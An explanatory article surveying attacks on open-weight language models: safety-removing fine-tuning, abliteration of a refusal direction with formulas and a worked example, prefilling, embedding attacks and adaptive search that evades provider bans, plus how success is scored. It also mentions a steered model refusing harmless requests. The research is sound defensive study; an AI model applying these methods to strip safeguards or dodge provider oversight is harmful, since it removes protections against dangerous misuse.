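# Attacks on open-weight AI models: what access to the weights adds

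## What a downloaded model lets an attacker do that an API does not

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the weights, for anyone to download, run and change. Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on their provider's computers, and customers can use them only by sending requests. Developers train both kinds to refuse dangerous requests, and people have found ways around the refusals of both. With an open-weight model, though, an attacker can also alter the model itself, in private and for as long as they like. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability.

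"Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". Most developers who publish weights do not release the training code or data, but an attacker does not need either.

### Weights, activations, gradients and APIs

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that define the function. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text, so they differ with every text.

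Gradients are derivatives. They measure how much a chosen score would change if each weight, or each part of the input, changed a little. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. Training then repeats one step many times over, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

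Developers can use this arithmetic to train a model to refuse requests. It works the same way whatever the trainer's goal, so anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program calls on another. When a model is served through an API, the customer's program sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, but the weights stay on those servers.

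### Refusal inside the model and filters around it

Developers add refusal late in training, usually by training the model on examples of refusals or on pairs of answers in which the refusal counts as the better one (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). This training changes the weights, so its effects are part of every downloaded copy. The model still contains a great deal of dangerous knowledge learned from text early in training, and refusal training mostly stops it from sharing that knowledge. As Kuo and colleagues point out, attackers who fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of new examples) are therefore often just removing the refusal and have little to teach the model.

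The other safeguards are separate programs and procedures that the provider runs around the model. An input filter reads the request before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer as it appears. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, has safety classifiers that check both requests and answers as the model writes them. Customers must accept 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises no retention. Since October 2026, resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request comes from, so that a ban can apply to one customer rather than the whole reseller.

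A downloaded model comes without these external safeguards unless the developer includes them, and even then running them is optional. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. A bundled filter helps a business that wants a well-behaved product, but an attacker will not run it. The only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the weights.

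### Levels of access

The standard terms for levels of access to a model come from auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box access (some view of the internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three grades. The terms also work for attackers, since auditors test a model largely by attacking it. Commercial services don't fit these grades exactly, so the table is organized by what an attacker can obtain. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer so that the model continues from them.

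| Access | What an attacker can change | What the provider sees | What the provider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat API | The wording of requests | Every request and answer, with the account behind it | Nearly everything: it can tighten filters, replace or withdraw the model, and ban the account |
| API with prefilling or token probabilities | The request and the opening of the answer; probabilities also show how near an attempt came to working | The same, including the prefilled words | The same, and it can switch the feature off |
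| Fine-tuning API | The weights, but only indirectly, through training examples that the attacker uploads | The training examples and all later use of the tuned model | It can reject the examples, delete the tuned model or close the service |
| Full weights | The weights, the activations, the way the model picks its words, and all the software around it | Nothing after the download | Nothing on existing copies; it can take down its own files and publish a newer version |

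Each level of access in the table allows techniques that the level above it does not. Casper and colleagues write that a tester with black-box access can write attacks by hand, reuse attacks that worked on another model, or improve a request by trial and error. The tester can use token probabilities to guide that trial and error. Attacks that compute gradients or alter activations need nearly full access.

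Charnock and colleagues note that even with the access described in the middle rows of the table, someone can analyse the token probabilities a model returns and work out facts about its size and internal design that the company meant to keep secret.

Providers can also withdraw access they once gave customers, and lately they have. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to customers as a powerful technique, but a prefilled request to Claude Fable 5 returns an error. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and those that had not recently used a tuned model in July, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Nobody can withdraw prefilling from a person who runs a downloaded model, because that person controls the text the model continues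 from.

### New operations, and nobody watching

An attacker who has the weights can perform operations that no chat service offers, such as editing the weights. The attacker also faces no defender who could log or limit the attempts, repair the weaknesses they expose, or cut off access. A download brings both advantages, but it is possible to have either one without the other. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor may run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Such an auditor can fine-tune the model and read its activations while the provider records every step. In contrast, someone who downloads a model and only types requests into it does nothing that a chat API would not allow, and gains only privacy and time.

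API providers do not reliably prevent attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourcing exercise that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Providers' main advantage is that they can change the model or the API once a problem appears, whereas an attack that works on a downloaded model will keep working on that copy. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found an update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. Providers can also fix the API without changing the model. Anthropic found customers altering conversations before sending back the model's encrypted reasoning, a known way to copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale, so it changed its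 API to reject reasoning that no longer matches the conversation that produced it.

Kuo and colleagues mention in passing that an adversary with open weights can freely combine, adapt and search over attacks.

An attacker who has downloaded a model can combine several attacks on the same copy. In a demonstration, Kuo and colleagues edited a model's weights to weaken refusal and then prefilled its answers. An API customer can combine only the operations that the provider offers. An attacker with the weights can also adapt an attack to the model, for instance by looking at the activations to see where an attempt failed and then changing the attempt. They can also search for an attack by running many variants and keeping whichever works.

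Kuo and colleagues write that API-served models do not allow combining, searching and adapting in the same way. This is clearly true of combinations that involve editing the weights, at least where the provider sells no fine-tuning. For searching, the difference is one of degree. Researchers have long attacked APIs with repeated attempts, revising each based on the last, and Kuo and colleagues cite several who did. But every failure on an API leaves a record, costs money and may lead to a ban, so the search has to be short or slow. On a private copy, an attacker can fail thousands of times unobserved. Combining therefore depends mainly on the new operations that access to the weights allows, searching depends mainly on the absence of a defender, and adapting depends on both.

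### Hard cases

The contrast between a download and an API is cleanest at the extremes. Several common situations fall between them.

A closed model stays closed only as long as its weights are secure. Anyone who obtains them through a leak or theft can do what the downloader of an open model can. The stolen or leaked model may also be easier to misuse, because its developer could rely on filters and account checks, which stay behind on the provider's servers, and may have put less effort into refusals that survive editing. Closed models are also more capable on average. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

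Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts the model and sells access through an API. The host can filter, log and ban, and an attacker who uses only that service gains nothing from the model being open. But the attacker can also download the same weights, look for a weakness in private and bring only the finished attack to the hosted version, where the host's filters are the one obstacle they have not tested the attack against. They can also move to a host with laxer rules, since each host's safeguards protect only its own service. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who fixes a flaw cannot make every host adopt the new version.

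An attacker can also change a model's weights through a fine-tuning API, without ever holding them. Several experiments used such services to show how fragile refusal training is. Providers respond by screening the uploaded examples and placing filters around the tuned model. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a common defence, judging each training example and each request only on its own, cannot reliably stop misuse, because items that are innocent individually can be harmful together. A fine-tuning customer is still more constrained than someone who downloads the weights, because the provider holds all the examples and later requests and can look for patterns across them, although Davies and colleagues warn that this too may be difficult with large datasets. The provider can also end the service, as OpenAI is doing.

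Some open-weight models are too big for most people to run on their own hardware. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, has 744 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, the weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte each, they still need about 370 gigabytes, while a good home graphics card has a few dozen. Almost anyone who wants to run the model must therefore rent machines, which again involves a third party. The rental company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it does not ordinarily read what customers do on its machines. The rental cost matters most for attacks that search through many variants, because each variant requires running the whole model again.

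A model's size does less to limit who benefits from tampering, because one well-funded person can strip the refusals from a large model and publish the result or host it for others. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The evidence here also has a gap for large models. Kuo and colleagues ran their attacks on models of one to eight billion parameters. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a systematic comparison of tampering attacks, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, still less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.2.

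### How researchers score an attack

Most experiments in this field report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under the attack. Researchers send the model a fixed list of these requests, then give each request and its answer to a judge, usually another language model. Kuo and colleagues used a judge that outputs yes or no for whether the exchange is harmful.

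The attack budget, the number of variants the attacker may try, enters the sum as well. Suppose there are $n$ requests and $N$ variants of the attack, and let $J$ be 1 when the judge calls the answer $y_{ij}$ to request $x_i$ under variant $j$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The best-of-$N$ success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le N} J(x_i, y_{ij})$$

A request therefore counts as answered if any variant worked on it, and different variants may work on different requests. Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration, which removes a direction in the model's activations that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with an added safeguard called SEAM, a variant picked at random succeeded on 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. For 93% of the requests, at least one of the 96 variants succeeded.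 The higher figure applies to an attacker who can run all 96 variants and tell which answer is good. That is easy when the attacker only needs to check whether the model refused, but much harder when they need to check whether the chemistry is right.

The same Llama model with no added safeguard gave harmful answers to 7% of the HarmBench requests before any attack and to 97% after abliteration. Small differences between papers, or even within one, deserve little weight. For another safeguard, TAR, Kuo and colleagues report a HarmBench success rate of 33% in their main results and 77% in their analysis of budgets, though they describe both as the same full search.

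Yes-or-no scoring also fails to distinguish a vague, half-useful answer from a detailed one. Hossain and colleagues instead used StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They chose it because it agrees closely with human raters. When tampering raised the StrongREJECT score, scores on three other safety tests tended to rise too, but the agreement was only partial, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. Mean StrongREJECT scores can't be ranked alongside success rates, because a mean of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of attacks succeeded.

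Clumsy tampering can also damage a model, leaving it with little knowledge even though it complies with every request. A judge that looks for compliance will rate such a model as highly dangerous. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks that reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some models looked harmful on the safety score but had probably lost the abilities that would make their help useful. The check is rough, since a model can keep its general knowledge and still give instructions that would fail in practice.

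## Changing the model: fine-tuning, weight edits and control of generation

Someone who holds a model's weights can weaken its refusals by training it further, by editing its weights or activations, or by writing the beginning of its answers. Training usually needs the most computing power. Writing the beginning of an answer needs almost none beyond that used to run the model.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, each of the $m$ new examples pairs a request $u_i$ with the answer $a_i$ that the trainer wants, and the loss is

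$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid u_i)$$

where $p_\theta(a_i\mid u_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $a_i$ to request $u_i$. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more likely. It has no term for requests outside the examples, so a model can lose its refusals while the training appears to go perfectly well.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that an attacker needs very few examples. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request, including ones not in the training data. Ten examples that taught only obedience, with no openly harmful content, had much the same effect on both models. Later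 models share this weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples raised attack success rates above 70% on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was no more resistant.

Ten examples can undo refusal training that used thousands or even millions, because the model can already both refuse and answer. The attacker's examples only need to make it answer instead of refusing, and a change that does this for ten harmful requests tends to do it for the rest.

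Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found some support for this in the weights. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in each block of weights. A single direction of change per block accounted for 49% of this sensitivity, compared with 27% for answering science questions. If refusal depends on so few directions, a small update can badly disrupt it while leaving most other abilities intact.

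Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary instruction-following data had this effect, though less than harmful data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained two models on randomly chosen harmless examples. They trained one version of each model by updating every weight and another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

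| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 69% | 7% | 74% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75% | 55% | 64% | 70% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2% | 68% | 5% | 74% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71% | 28% | 58% | 51% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 45% | 65% | 9% | 72% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on a hundred harmless examples broke the refusals of both models. The Llama model also lost a fifth of its MMLU score, twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues allow (on a related test) for a successful attack. The Qwen model lost only 6%, which would be within that limit. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its high rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of danger. LoRA damaged refusals and knowledge less, but with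 enough data it also eroded the Llama model's refusals.

The kind of data also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. General and coding instructions usually weakened refusals, while school maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama-3.1-8B complied with under 1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instructions, and at most 1.4% after training on maths or medicine. The one exception was a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, in which maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points.

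The pattern probably arises because instruction data pair requests of every sort with immediate helpful answers, so training on them makes a helpful opening more likely whatever the request. Other researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose gradients work against refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested that idea by training models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training. These models still answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% for models trained on random examples. Unusual examples can therefore make the damage worse, but they aren't necessary to cause it.

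An attacker can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, designed training that breaks the link between the opening words of a refusal and the rest of it. They applied it to 13 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters and, using a larger training set, to three commercial models. Safety scores, the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, fell by about 50 percentage points on average. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94% to 34% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from nearly 100% to 43%. The tuned models often open with a refusal phrase and then comply. Because the examples contain nothing harmful, a provider that screens uploads for harmful content has little to reject. However, the researchers did not try to preserve the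 models' general abilities, so the scores do not show how useful the harmful answers would be.

Their comparison runs also show that a hundred harmless examples can destroy a model's refusals or barely affect them, depending on how the training is done. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, their Llama-3.1-8B safely handled 79% of the requests in the HEx-PHI test set. Guo, Chen and colleagues used a tenth as many examples and got the same model to give harmful answers to 75% of the requests in that set. The two groups used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

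### Removing the refusal direction

Direct weight edits need no training. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on how far this point lies along a single direction.

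To find the direction, they ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged its activations over each group. Let $\mu$ be the mean for the harmful requests and $\nu$ the mean for the harmless ones, at the same layer and position. The refusal direction $r$ is the difference between them, scaled to length one, and abliteration replaces every activation $x$ with $x'$:

$$r=\frac{\mu-\nu}{\lVert \mu-\nu\rVert},\qquad x' = x-(x\cdot r)\,r$$

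The dot product $x\cdot r$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. Subtracting $(x\cdot r)\,r$ from $x$ removes that component and leaves the part of $x$ perpendicular to $r$ unchanged.

Take an imaginary model with only two dimensions. Suppose its harmful requests average $\mu=(5,4)$ and its harmless ones $\nu=(2,0)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $r=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A new harmful request produces the activation $x=(5,5)$. Its component along $r$ is $5\times0.6+5\times0.8=7$, and removal gives

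$$x'=(5,5)-7\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$$

A harmless request at $(3,-1)$ has a component of 1 along $r$, and removing it moves the request to $(2.4,\,-1.8)$. Before the edit, the two requests had components of 7 and 1, a difference that later layers could use. Now both components are 0, so nothing along $r$ can trigger a refusal. The two points still differ in the other dimension, which might carry the topic of the request. A real model loses one dimension out of thousands, which helps explain why it can still work normally.

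An attacker can make this change each time the model runs, or build it into the weights once. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the permanent version is

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$$

Layers edited this way can no longer write anything along $r$, and Arditi and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same effect.

They tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

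On HarmBench, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of requests. The edited Llama 2 models did so for only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Without that prompt, they gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of requests, and anyone who runs a model privately can leave the prompt out.

The edit had little effect on the models' performance. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, possibly because those subjects are close to what models refuse to discuss. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. The method requires only harmful requests, whereas fine-tuning on harmful data also requires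 harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and say that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" as much as for refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Several components of refusal remained after ablation. Removing one direction therefore often breaks refusals but doesn't remove everything that produces them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several newer models with their predecessors and concluded that the method is "not uniformly" harder to use on the newer ones.

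Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleave*, showed that edits to the weights can be selective enough for ordinary checks to miss them.

Another attack changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's first layer, instead of the weights. A typed request can only use vectors that belong to real tokens, but someone who runs the model can feed in any vector and use gradients to adjust it gradually until a harmful answer becomes likely. Hossain and colleagues include embedding attacks alongside fine-tuning in their comparison. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) proposes also using changes to weights and activations as a stress test, under harsher conditions than the model would normally face.

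### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling changes neither the weights nor the request. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $\hat y_{1:k}$, and the model continues from there:

$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{1:k})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $P$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. Refusal training mainly makes refusal words likely at the very start of an answer. If the answer already begins as though the model had agreed, a refusal is less likely to follow.

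*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models. The 179 requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each kind of opening came in five versions written for each request. An attack counted as successful only if two separate judges rated the answer as strongly helpful. The best single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for several other large models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. When the attacker could try all 23 kinds, success came close to 100% for nearly every model. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones of the same family.

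Some of that success comes from repeated attempts. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to match the number of attempts in the attack, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. Other models refused far more consistently, so prefilling accounts for most of their rise in harmful answers. With prefilling, even the most resistant large model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and this may give it a chance to go back to refusing. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings but not ones tailored to them.

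Kuo and colleagues got much weaker results when they used the same opening for every request. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the fixed opening raised the success rate from 13% to 20% on one test set, from 5% to 10% on another and from 7% to 11% on HarmBench. It had a larger effect on the smaller Llama models, roughly doubling the rate on the first test set. Prefilling seems to need either openings that suit the request or many attempts, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can use both.

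### Does refusal training only suppress what a model knows?

The usual explanation for all these results is that refusal training suppresses dangerous knowledge without deleting it and acts mainly on the first words of an answer. The first claim has better support than the second.

Abliteration gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge is still in the model. The edit removes something from the model without teaching it anything, so if the model then writes a detailed harmful answer, the content must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmful answers is weaker evidence because the examples might themselves teach the model something. But most of these experiments score only compliance, so they are better evidence of a model's willingness to answer than of how much dangerous knowledge its refusals were blocking.

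Qi and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning might make models forget their safety training. Cao and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model that has lost its refusals still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two groups about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

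The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, where harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. The separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, and to 87% in the others. Across all versions, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to have less separation left (a rank correlation of −0.87). This is consistent with a model that still detects harm but no longer refuses in response. Cao and colleagues point out that a probe shows what information the activations carry, which may differ from what the model uses. Recognising a dangerous request also takes much less knowledge than answering it well, so the probes can't show how much dangerous knowledge remains.

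After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten safety examples, which brought the rate of harmful answers to 0%. They conclude that the model had kept its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This quick recovery alone is weak evidence for that, since ten examples can also teach a model to comply, and the model might have relearned which requests are harmful from its general knowledge. A test without retraining is more convincing. When the researchers forced answers to begin with a refusal phrase, harmful answers fell from 60% to 2% in one damaged model and from 86% to 35% in another.

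The two groups disagree about where in the network the damage is. Guo, Chen and colleagues copied a final-layer activation from the safe model into the damaged one and restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. They consider the final layer the main cause. But the model computes its next word directly from that activation, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues saw damaged and undamaged versions diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which casts doubt on an explanation based only on the final layer.

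The success of prefilling and the effect of forced refusal phrases both suggest that the first words of an answer matter a great deal, but they can't be the whole mechanism. If they were, Kuo and colleagues' fixed opening should have had a larger effect on the eight-billion-parameter model, and the models that Guo, Xu and colleagues tuned should not begin with a refusal and then help.

Kuo and colleagues also examined the activations of a one-billion-parameter model after abliteration. Before the model wrote anything, its activations for harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate. Partway through its answers, the activations for the harmful requests it was answering had moved toward those for harmless ones. The model refused every harmful request whose activations stayed separate, and also some whose activations had moved. Refusal may therefore depend on what happens during the answer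 as well as at its start, though this evidence comes from one small model.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling in models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, recommends running a safety classifier on the model's activations for the request. Prefilling cannot change these activations because, in these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefilled text comes after the request. Like other external filters, such a classifier would help only where someone other than the attacker hosts the model.

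The suppression account describes models that learned dangerous material first and refusal afterwards, so it should apply less well to a model that never learned the material. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It compared ten models before and after abliteration and found that those with refusal training alone were the most fragile, while those whose developers had also filtered and rewritten the early training text were partly robust.

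Even so, training of that kind may not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested three open-weight models against tampering that requires no training. The models were Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its early training; and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a safeguard meant to wreck the model if anyone fine-tunes it for harm. One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the models' internal activations. The study found substantial increases in harmful answers and concluded that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning are brittle against these methods, which need less compute.

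## Searching for an attack that works

Fine-tuning, abliteration and prefilling attacks each have many versions. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its length, step size and training algorithm. An edit to the weights can vary in location and strength. Attackers seldom know in advance which version will work on a particular model, so they usually use adaptive search. They try many variants, score each one, keep the best and use the results to choose what to try next.

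### Private search and watched search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates the method for proposing new ones. The proposals can come from gradients, a second language model or a person. The researchers ran such loops against 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of known attacks worked as little as 1% of the time, while a search worked over 95% of the time.

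Those attacks changed the text a model reads, not its weights. The result still matters for open-weight models, because someone who holds the weights can run the same loop over many more kinds of change. They also learn more from each failed attempt, because they can measure whether it made a refusal slightly less probable and, if so, continue in that direction.

On an API, each attempt is visible to a provider who can react. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that after each failure the provider bans the account with probability $q$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

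$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.05$, this comes to about 17%. With a private copy, $q$ is zero, so an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. These numbers are invented, and a banned attacker may open another account, but even modest detection can cut a search short. A provider that patches the weakness during the search also lowers $p$.

### How success grows with the number of tries

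If $N$ tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Repeating the attack without improving it raises the chance of at least one success to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

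Even repeating a request can have this effect, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no attack. A judge that checked for specific and convincing content found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

One reason real tries are not independent is that requests differ in difficulty, so a single $p$ misdescribes them. Suppose each try works 2% of the time on half the requests and never works on the other half. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but no number of tries will get the attacker past 50% of the requests.

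Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by letting the chance of success vary from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

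$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that still hold out now shrinks as a power of $N$, far more slowly than in the simple formula. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a value the researchers used in simulations, halving that share takes almost six times as many tries. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler estimate.

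A ranking of attacks holds only for a given number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

The other reason is that variants resemble one another. Two edits to neighbouring layers of a model may well fail on the same requests, so the second adds little to the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment in which every stored response was genuine but all the tries for a request were copies of one attempt, which made the best-of-$N$ figure meaningless. The paper recommends reporting how many of the $N$ responses are distinct.

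### What 96 variants achieved

Kuo and colleagues measured how much trying more variants helps abliteration. Their main target was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The 96 variants differed in which layer they edited and how strongly. The researchers picked variants either at random or by their ranking on a separate validation set of requests. The table shows success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, beside the rates the simple formula predicts from a single random variant's 4% success rate.

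| Variants tried | Predicted if independent | Picked at random | Picked on the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 26% | 70% |
| 20 | 56% | 39% | 72% |
| All 96 | 98% | 73% | 73% |

The prediction is close for five variants but far too high for 96, because no variant worked on the remaining 27% of requests. The 4% average also understates how well the best variant works. Most variants did almost nothing, but one worked on more than half of the requests, so an attacker who finds it has little need for the other 95.

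Even with ranking, the attacker must run every variant on the validation requests. But they only have to do this once, because the chosen edit then works on new requests. Keeping several variants is more reliable than keeping one. On HarmBench, the top-ranked variant succeeded on only 8% of requests, while the top five together succeeded on 90%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the budget need not grow with model size. In their one-billion and eight-billion-parameter models, 20 random variants achieved about two thirds of the success rate of the full search. In their three-billion-parameter model, 20 variants achieved only about 43% of the full rate, so the evidence for the claim is mixed.

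### Why the best of many overstates a single attack

The 73% in the table is for all 96 edited models together. The best single model found on the validation set reached 58%.

The gap is wider for TAR, a safeguard trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks. On BeaverTails, the full search succeeded on 26% of requests, but the top-ranked variant succeeded on only 6%. Different requests gave way to different variants, and no single edit did much. (The paper's totals for TAR conflict on AdvBench, at 62% and 68%, as they do on HarmBench.)

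Picking the best of many answers also magnifies the judge's mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, and its errors are independent. With 96 tries per request, the attack would appear to succeed on 62% of requests even if it never worked. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the effect smaller.

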